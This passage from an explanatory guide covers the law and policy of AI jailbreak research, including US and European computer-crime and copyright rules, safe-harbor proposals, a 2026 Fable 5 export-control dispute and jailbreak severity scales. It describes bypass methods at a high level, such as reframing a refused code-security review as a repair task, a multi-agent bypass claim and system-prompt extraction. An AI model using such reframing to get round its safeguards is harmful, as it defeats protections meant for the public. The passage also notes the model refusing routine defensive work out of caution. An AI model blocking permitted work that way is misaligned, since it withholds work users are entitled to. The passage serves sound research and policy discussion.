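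In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), two computer scientists wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to rule that the First Amendment protected their study. The judge dismissed the case without deciding that question, because he held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, but the facts are close to those of jailbreak research, in which people with ordinary accounts test a company's system in ways its terms prohibit.

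The Supreme Court took up the question a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license plate database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, 6–3, that he had not violated the CFAA. A person exceeds authorized access by getting information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files or databases. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose isn't enough. The Court compared the test to whether a gate is up or down, but in a footnote it left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts can too.

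Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a researcher who logs in to ChatGPT with their own password has authorized access. OpenAI could argue that the model's refusals are a further access restriction and that a jailbreak circumvents it. The difficulty is that the model composes the forbidden answer on the spot, for someone who is allowed to send it messages, so the refusal doesn't restrict access to a stored file. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list the CFAA among the laws developers could use to sue researchers, but acknowledge that its application to attacks on AI models is complicated.

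The developer's case is stronger when a jailbreak extracts something that already exists, such as a hidden system prompt. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used manipulative prompts to get OpenEvidence's system prompt. The suit included computer misuse and trade secret claims. Pathway was not a safety researcher, but the case shows that companies will try to use these laws against people who attack a model with words. If a jailbreak makes an AI agent open another customer's files, it is hard to see why a court would treat it differently from any other break-in.

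A personal ban also increases a researcher's legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that violating terms of use does not by itself create liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But it found Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opens a second account after a developer has told them in writing to stay away is therefore taking a much bigger risk than one who has only violated the terms.

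### What counts as good-faith research

In May 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and using the findings primarily to promote security or safety. *Safe Harbor*, a guide from HackerOne, which runs many firms' bug bounties, uses nearly the same words and gives extortion as an example of bad faith.

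Jailbreaking fits some parts of this definition better than others. A researcher can avoid harm by stopping once the jailbreak has clearly worked and by not sharing the output. But someone who wanted the forbidden answer for themselves and only later decided to write a paper would have trouble meeting the "solely" requirement.

The biggest uncertainty is whether a jailbreak counts as a "security flaw". One that gets a chatbot to write malware probably does, but one that gets it to write racist jokes may not. HackerOne has asked the Justice Department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Longpre and colleagues propose closing this gap by extending the definition to any attempt to elicit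 behavior that a developer's usage policy normally disallows.

The 2022 policy also tells prosecutors not to charge people with exceeding authorized access merely because they broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. This may help jailbreakers more, because it should cover most tests of consumer chatbots, whether or not they count as security research.

The policy only guides federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. It doesn't stop a developer from suing, and it doesn't bind the states, which have their own computer crime laws.

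### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201, written with measures like DVD encryption in mind, prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the U.S. Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress makes the final decision. Security researchers already had an exemption by 2023, when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported the request and wanted it to cover other kinds of harmful output.

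The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) called the research valuable and said it probably infringed no copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption as unnecessary. The supporters had pointed to three kinds of barrier, and the Office doubted that researchers were circumventing any of them in the sense of the statute:

- A login page is a real lock. But researchers who open a new account and enter a valid password don't break it, even if the terms forbid them to have the account.
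- Rate limits cap how quickly a user can send prompts. They make people wait, and nobody needs a key to get past them.
- Safeguards such as refusals and filters let through an almost infinite variety of prompts, so they don't control access to a work. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the same processing as any other prompt and doesn't switch anything off.

The Office also thought an exemption wouldn't have solved the researchers' problem. A developer could still have closed their accounts, because its power to do so comes from running the service and writing the terms. In the Office's view, an unnecessary exemption might do harm by implying that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

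The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson, an Office official, emphasized that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning behind the denial "actually good news" because the Office had made clear that common research techniques don't violate section 1201 on their own.

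That seems right, but the Office's interpretation doesn't bind courts, and the Office repeatedly described the evidence before it as thin. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these requests, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt the model was trained to hide would be circumvention. Under both statutes, then, extracting hidden text is riskier than getting an answer the model was meant to refuse.

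The Office was skeptical that section 1201 had deterred anyone. It noted that one team had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble. The same team cut back its tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. This supports the Office's view that bans are the main obstacle. But studies that researchers abandon out of fear are hard to document, and the Office received no concrete example of one.

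The U.S. Copyright Office has since opened the next round of exemption rulemaking, with petitions due by August 24, 2026. It published a proposed rule on October 28. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Publishing the result

The First Amendment protects publishing much more strongly than testing. An article about the weaknesses of a chatbot used by millions of people is speech on a matter of public concern, and the US government can almost never block such speech before publication. In a rare exception in 1979, a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case within months, after similar material appeared elsewhere. Only the last of the six levels in section 1, the harmful output itself, could plausibly lead to a similar case.

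The First Amendment does not release people from their promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a source to sue two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him. A researcher who breaks an NDA by publishing a jailbreak could face a similar suit, however newsworthy the jailbreak is.

Companies have a harder time using ordinary terms of use to punish criticism. X, the social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports about hate speech on the site. X alleged that the group had broken its terms by scraping posts, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. If other courts agree with the judge, a developer that can prove a researcher broke its testing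 rules may still be unable to collect anything for the bad publicity.

Section 1201 also prohibits distributing tools made mainly for circumvention, and the exemptions granted every three years don't cover distribution. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. If jailbreak prompts aren't circumvention, as the Copyright Office believes, the ban on distributing tools shouldn't prevent anyone from posting them.

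Publishing a jailbreak carries much more legal risk when the author intends to help a criminal or knows they are doing so. Federal law makes it a crime to teach bomb-making with the intent that the lesson be used for a violent crime, or to teach it to someone the teacher knows plans to use it that way. Posting a prompt to prove that a safeguard fails meets neither condition, but sending a working version to a stranger who has just described whom they want to hurt very likely meets the second.

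In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let a murder victim's relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help murderers. Few researchers would concede that, so the case is a weak precedent against them. But a researcher can learn of criminal use after publishing. If readers write that a jailbreak for producing phishing emails has stopped working for their scam, and the researcher sends them a repaired prompt, the claim to have been informing the public no longer helps much.

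Some outputs are also illegal to publish. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime in many circumstances to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. A researcher who wants to show that an image generator can produce nude images of a celebrity should describe the result rather than post it.

### Material that is illegal to make or hold

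A researcher whose jailbreak produces sexual images of children can commit a crime before publishing anything. US law covers AI-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and a separate provision covers obscene drawings and cartoons. Neither has an exemption for research. People who have fewer than three illegal images have a narrow defense if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A researcher who emails an image to the developer as proof of the flaw could lose that defense.

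In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed, on constitutional grounds, a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children in his own home. The judge left the charges of producing and distributing the images in place, and the government appealed the dismissal. A researcher would be reckless to rely on this decision, because testing an image generator produces images.

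A developer's permission doesn't make it legally safe to test whether a model can produce child abuse images. Longpre and colleagues point out that a company can promise not to sue but can't promise that the state won't prosecute, and they ask governments to provide clear rules for this kind of testing. The UK government moved in that direction in November 2025, when it announced plans to let authorized testers, such as AI developers and child protection organizations, run these tests. Anyone else who suspects that a model can produce such images should report the suspicion without testing it.

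### The UK and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to access a program or data without authorization and includes no defense for research. It also prohibits supplying an article that one believes is likely to be used for computer misuse, which could matter to someone who posts a prompt that reliably produces working malware. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. A defense written for software flaws might not cover jailbreaks, for the same reason that the US policy might not.

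British terrorism law creates a risk that Americans don't have. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person can commit an offense by making or keeping a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A saved chat with bomb instructions would be such a record. Since 2019 the act has expressly recognized academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses, but a hobbyist would have to persuade the court that their own excuse was reasonable.

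EU countries have their own criminal codes, but a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets common minimum rules. According to its preamble, breaking terms of service should not, on its own, lead to criminal liability. Portugal went further in December 2025 and exempted good-faith security research from punishment, on conditions that include prompt reporting and limits on profit. European law is generally moving in researchers' favor, but the new rules are mostly about software, and people who jailbreak chatbots will have to argue that the rules cover their work.

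### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

If the statutes mostly don't apply, researchers' main problem is what developers may do under their own terms of use. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers and other experts, proposed a safe harbor to address this. More than 350 researchers, lawyers, journalists and others signed a public letter supporting the proposal.

The paper compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some had safe harbors, but these covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts, and generally not jailbreaks. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The paper found an appeals process for suspended users at only three of the seven (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney).

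"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that public interest researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most. It repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who was investigating whether the system reproduced copyrighted film images. The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the people involved. Its account of how researchers felt is based on informal conversations with colleagues, and it acknowledges that this left out anyone who had been too worried to start such research. The paper is good evidence that bans happened, but it can't show how common they were.

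The proposal asks developers for two separate commitments, because a promise not to sue is no use to a researcher whose account has gone.

| | Legal safe harbor | Technical safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Protects against | Lawsuits by the developer | Account suspensions and bans |
| Main promises | No claims under the CFAA or section 1201; no enforcement of terms that prohibit the research; a public statement of the researcher's good faith if someone else sues | Reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers; independent review of access requests; appeals; reinstatement after a mistake |
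| Does not protect against | Criminal prosecution | Bans for breaking the research rules |

In return, researchers would test only systems within the program's scope, report flaws promptly, and avoid harming users or looking at other people's data. They would keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would be illegal. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition on developers is that a company must not be the only judge of good faith. Otherwise, it could withdraw protection from any researcher whose findings it disliked.

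### Would a safe harbor shelter attackers?

The objection from section 2, that attackers would claim to be researchers too, also applies to safe harbors. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how people behaved, not on who they said they were. A court or reviewer examining the case afterwards would deny protection to anyone who had broken the law or the reporting rules, so misuse would be no easier than it is today.

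A safe harbor from lawsuits is unlikely to help people who want to misuse a model. Someone trying to make a nerve agent doesn't worry about being sued for breach of contract. The safe harbor also doesn't change the model's refusals and classifiers, and the company can still sue anyone who breaks its conditions.

It is less convincing about bans. Suspending an account is meant to stop someone whose intentions are still unknown, possibly just before an attempt succeeds. If OpenAI had to prove bad faith first, an attacker could use the extra days to get the instructions.

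The paper describes telling researchers from attackers as the main difficulty and proposes two ways to do it. In one, developers would let trusted institutions such as universities approve researchers in advance. Those researchers would use traceable API keys, and the institution would be responsible for any misuse. An attacker would then have to deceive an institution that could lose its own access. Like the ethics review in section 2, this would leave out most hobbyists and freelancers.

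In the other, the developer suspends accounts as it does now, but offers a transparent appeal and restores access for researchers who followed the rules. Attackers gain nothing while an appeal is pending, but a researcher with a conference deadline might lose weeks of work. The paper suggests that researchers could register their studies beforehand, which should speed up appeals because a reviewer could compare the prompts with a dated plan. This combination looks like the best option for independent researchers, provided that developers answer appeals within a few days.

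Judging people by their conduct also doesn't deal with well-meaning researchers who publish too much. Under the paper's model rules, someone could report a universal jailbreak, wait 90 days and post the exact prompt, even if the developer had found no fix. According to the paper, disclosure policies often have stricter criteria for the most dangerous exploits. A safe harbor for jailbreaks would need similar criteria, or it could protect a publication that does more damage than most attackers do.

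### What developers have adopted since

OpenAI moved first, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

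On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, waive restrictive terms to a limited extent, and support the researcher if a third party sues. HackerOne's guide expressly covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Under the guide, the company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith and can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

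This is mainly a legal safe harbor. Waiving the terms of use removes one reason for banning a researcher, but HackerOne's summary of the commitments contains no promise to keep accounts open. The safe harbor also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher whose jailbreak works on both Claude and Gemini would therefore need protection from both developers.

HackerOne applies its older safe harbor for software research to new programs by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Those that opt in get a badge on their program page. Opting in doesn't change the program's scope, so researchers should check both the badge and the list of what they may test.

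HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic's bug bounty page on HackerOne still had no AI safe harbor selected. The program excluded jailbreaks and left good faith to Anthropic's "sole determination", the condition Longpre and colleagues had most wanted to remove. An older Anthropic program, now closed, carried HackerOne's software badge even though its text gave Anthropic the same power, so a badge doesn't guarantee that a company's rules match HackerOne's principles.

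OpenAI and Google run their bounties outside HackerOne, so their lack of a HackerOne badge is weak evidence of how they treat researchers. On March 25, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that accepts some reports of misuse risks that wouldn't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers who rely on it need to check that their specific jailbreak is in scope before testing.

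Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to report them to a dedicated email address. But its promise not to sue covers research that follows the rules of its bounty program, and those rules exclude jailbreaks. Anyone who uses that address without prior authorization is relying on Anthropic's goodwill, and would be wise to ask for a written assurance before sending the details.

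## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to swear can break the same clause of the terms of use as one that helps somebody attack a power grid. A researcher has to judge how much harm a jailbreak could do to decide how urgently to report it and how much of it to keep secret. In September 2025, Kate S of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute listed how to judge severity among the open questions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They thought it was especially hard when the grader doesn't know where the model is being used. Nine months later, a leading model went offline for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about severity.

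### The Fable 5 dispute

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so it gave access only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. In 2026, events ran as follows:

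- June 9: Anthropic released both models.
- June 10: Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. The date comes from an automated timeline in ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Faces Jailbreak Claims and Security Concerns*.
- June 11: Amazon called US officials in the evening about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
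- June 12: Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the company received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Willison (2026), who had a script greeting Fable 5 about once a minute, got his last reply just before 10 p.m.
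- June 26: The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again.
- June 30: The government lifted the export controls.
- July 1: Fable 5 returned to the public.

Pliny's claim and Amazon's report were separate findings. Pliny posted screenshots on X and described using several AI agents to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. This definition includes severity, so a bypass that achieves little would not count as a jailbreak. By June 30, however, Anthropic was describing the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as "minor", acknowledging that there had been some.

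Amazon's report probably led to the export control order. Anthropic and Axios both trace the order to that report, and Axios spoke to people on both sides. 0DIN, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks of AI models, instead blamed Pliny's post.

### Three accounts of Amazon's report

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and coauthored the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, has given the most detailed public description of the report. Anthropic had sent her a copy and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but fixed it when asked to do that instead. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs.

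| | US officials | Anthropic | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the report show? | A way to reach parts of Mythos that threaten national security | A way to get routine defensive work that the safeguards block out of caution | The ordinary work of finding, fixing and testing |
| Was it a jailbreak? | Yes | A minor one | No |
| What was the right response? | Fix it or suspend the model at once | Keep the model online (Anthropic later blocked the technique anyway) | Leave the model alone |

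These accounts differ partly because the people giving them were assessing different things. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. Someone who thinks this way would find any hole in Fable 5's safeguards alarming, whatever people have obtained through it so far. Anthropic looked at what the model had produced, and Moussouris looked at what the researchers had asked for.

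A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Willison quotes a later Axios article in which such a source suggested that the solution might be for everyone to feel "safe, secure and happy", a standard that engineers can't test a classifier against.

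Anthropic and Moussouris agree that the output was harmless, and disagree mainly about whether the word "jailbreak" applies. Each has a point. Fable 5 refused the task under one description and did it under another, which looks like a bypass. But Anthropic would rather have allowed the task, and had blocked it only as part of its safety margin (see section 1).

In one case, which fits Anthropic's account less well, Fable 5 wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's later post on what Fable 5 should refuse lists exploit development among "high-risk" activities, which the classifiers are supposed to block, so this output was not clearly inside the safety margin. Anthropic's case for calling it minor depends on whether attackers could have got the same code elsewhere.

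### Could other models do the same?

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi is especially relevant because it is an open-weight model (see section 1).

This is good evidence that the output gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran the test itself, while one of its products was offline and it had strong reasons to want a reassuring result. The flaws were also easy ones, and some were already public, so they could have been in a model's training data.

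The test also doesn't show the limits of the technique. A more informative experiment would be to ask Fable 5 to fix code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable 5 found those flaws too, the government's alarm would look much more reasonable. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such an experiment, but Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

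CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". Moussouris, who signed it, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The letter is evidence of how much defenders value these models, but it isn't much evidence about this particular jailbreak.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

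- Capability gain, also called uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other widely available models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
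- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. A jailbreak that works with one prompt, on the first or second try, scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user must be with language models. If a jailbreak takes an experienced prompter forty tries but produces something a professional hacker couldn't have written, it is high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

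The capability gain score also depends on the quality of the model's output. If a jailbroken model produces twenty supposed exploits and only two work, the attacker needs the expertise to pick those two out, so the score is lower.

The grader adds up the four scores, and the total gives a level:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or "Informational" |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
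| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the company's examples of the highest and lowest levels. The CJS-4 example is a prompt that anyone can find online and that switches off safety behavior across many kinds of attack. The CJS-0 example is getting a model to produce a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (an old way to attack databases) that appears in common tutorials.

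### Why zero capability gain ends the scoring

If a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, the grader records CJS-0 without scoring the other three axes.

The tutorial example shows why the scale needs this rule. The technique might be public, work on the first try and extend to a dozen other textbook attacks. Without the rule, it could score high on three axes, and a developer would have to treat material from a beginner's course as a serious threat.

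There is also a mathematical reason for the rule. The danger of a jailbreak is roughly the product of what each attack gains, the number of tasks it works for and the number of people who can use it. Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, so adding scores is a fair shortcut when each level is several times worse than the last. The rule corrects for the case where a factor is zero, which makes the whole product zero but leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

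The Amazon finding would presumably score CJS-0 under this rule, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic would then have proposed a scale that gives little weight to the report that led to its product going offline. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and Amazon helped draft the scale, but it does make capability gain the score most worth debating.

The rule has a worse problem when many models are weak at once. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search found none after more than $14,200. If somebody then jailbroke Fable 5 and got what a jailbroken Grok would also have provided, a grader who counted Grok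 as an existing tool would find almost no capability gain. The least careful developer would thus lower the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks. If all four models failed together, each company could argue that its own jailbreak added little because the other three models were also jailbroken.

A grader could avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model only with tools that give the answer without a jailbreak. But attackers don't care whether a tool needs a jailbreak, so leaving out the tools that do would overstate what the new jailbreak adds. It would be sensible to record the comparison both with and without them.

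### Why the result can go up but not down

The sum of the scores is provisional. A grader may raise the level but may not lower it. Anthropic lists some possible reasons for raising it:

- The output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- Nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, because it exploits something fundamental about the model.
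- The jailbreak combines with other open findings into something worse.

A sum can easily hide a case like these, because a catastrophic result on one axis can be combined with zeros on the others. The ban on lowering the total serves a different purpose. Developers will usually do the scoring, and a company that could lower the result would be strongly tempted to do so when a journalist asked about it. But the ban covers only the total. A company that wants a low rating can still give low scores on the axes, and a zero for capability gain is enough to settle the rating.

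### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software used by a huge number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers remotely. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find it at different dates.

Two of its three versions take place in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The scoring then goes roughly like this:

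1. Capability gain is well above zero, because the attacker learns about a way into servers that nobody else can find.
2. Breadth depends on the technique. If it finds only Log4Shell, it scores 0. If it also finds flaws of other types, it scores more.
3. Ease of weaponization depends on how much work remains between the model's answer and a working attack.
4. Discoverability depends on who knows the technique.
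5. The sum sets the minimum level. A critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for going higher, so even a technique with no breadth could end up with a severe rating.

In the third version, the model does the same thing as in the others, but the scenario takes place today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the grader stops at step 1 with CJS-0.

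A severity score should therefore include the date it was assigned. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months of June 2026. If she is right, a jailbreak rated high that summer may be much less serious by the following spring, even if Anthropic never fixed it.

### How publication changes the score

The discoverability score depends partly on whether the researcher makes the technique public. A technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. According to Mitchell, the scale also has a separate category for techniques that a tester could find with standard effort.

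Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that speeds up expert attackers and works for several kinds of attack. She reports it privately and tells nobody else, so it scores 0 for discoverability. A month later she posts the exact prompt. The model hasn't changed, but the jailbreak's total score rises by the maximum for discoverability. That could move it up to the next level, which Anthropic regards as several times more serious.

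The score also depends on how much she reveals. Announcing only that the jailbreak exists should barely change it. Posting the method raises discoverability to its highest rating, and posting the exact prompt may also increase ease of weaponization.

Publication doesn't always change the score. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at CJS-0 however widely it spreads. And if anybody could stumble on the technique, it already has the full score. Programmers ask chatbots to fix code all day, so keeping Amazon's technique secret could never have protected much.

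A 0 for confidentiality can also be misleading, because somebody else may find the same jailbreak next week. The draft's condition that the reporter be "trusted" is another complication, because a well-known security company that promises silence will probably meet it, while a teenager with an anonymous email address may not, even if both keep the secret equally well.

Researchers can grade a jailbreak on this axis twice, once as things stand and once as if they had already published it. The difference between the two scores is roughly the danger that publication would add. Like the rest of the scale, it measures only what attackers gain, not any benefit to users or other developers.

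### Other scales

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. The table compares the framework with three other scales.

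| Scale | Scope | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Cyberattacks | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Level 0 to 4 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Cyberattacks | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery (0 to 3 each) | Low to critical |
| CNAS | Any subject | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | Four separate judgments |
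| 0DIN | Drugs, weapons, copyright and other subjects | Models and vendors affected, range of subjects, danger of the output | Score from 0 to 10 |

The forum's framework is very close to Anthropic's draft, including the baseline that moves as other tools improve. Tom's Hardware noticed the similarity but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in the forum's version. The forum stresses that developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, using ordinary policies and security ratings.

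The forum also defines the top of the scale differently. A 3 for capability gain means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as the same model without safeguards. This is easier to measure than whether experts would work faster, because a developer can run both versions on the same tasks. On its own, though, this standard could give a 3 to a jailbreak of a model that can't hack even without safeguards, so the zero for jailbreaks that add nothing to existing tools has to be applied first.

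CNAS proposed its four axes in June 2026 for a government process that would receive and assess jailbreaks. Universality and diffusion correspond roughly to breadth and discoverability. "Unlocks" combines two separate questions, how dangerous the output is and whether people could get it elsewhere. For example, a chatbot's instructions for a well-known poison may be very dangerous but also available in a library.

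Depth, which has no direct counterpart in the other scales, is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. CNAS points out that the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single replies within hours and for longer agentic work within days. Anthropic reported this in the model's documentation, yet the export controls came only after Amazon's report, which seems to have involved much less.

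0DIN also needs a scale, to rank the techniques people submit for payment. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score that rises with the number of models and companies affected, the range of subjects and the danger of the output. Software measures the output by checking the model's answers to standard test requests, and an answer has to reach a set threshold to qualify for a bounty. The tests originally covered four subjects: crystal meth, nerve agents, the text of Harry Potter and censorship about Tiananmen Square. After a year of submissions, 0DIN increased the number of subjects to seven because attackers kept applying the same technique to new ones.

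These criteria don't include whether the information is available elsewhere or whether the technique is public. A jailbreak that makes five companies' chatbots recite a children's book could therefore do well at 0DIN, even though people could borrow the book from a library. The criteria make sense for a bounty, because a technique that works on five companies' models is valuable to defenders even when the test output is harmless. But they would be a poor guide to whether publishing a jailbreak is dangerous.

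Capability gain is a poor guide to some other harms, because the output does the damage directly, without first making an attacker more capable. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to die, it doesn't matter that similar messages exist elsewhere on the internet. The same is true of sexual images of a real person. A researcher should not apply the zero rule to these harms.

All four scales also barely reflect where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* contrasts a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot, which may embarrass the company, with the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's live systems, which could shut the company down. The basic scores in CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that software security has used for nearly two decades, similarly don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach it. According to Resilient Cyber,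 the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on these scores. Basing an export ban solely on a jailbreak score would be just as risky.

### Who should grade

Developers have an interest in low severity scores, because a high score attracts bad press and regulators' attention and creates work. Anthropic, for example, has promised to begin deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. Developers also have the best evidence, because they can test a prompt against the model without its safeguards and search their logs to see whether anyone else has used it.

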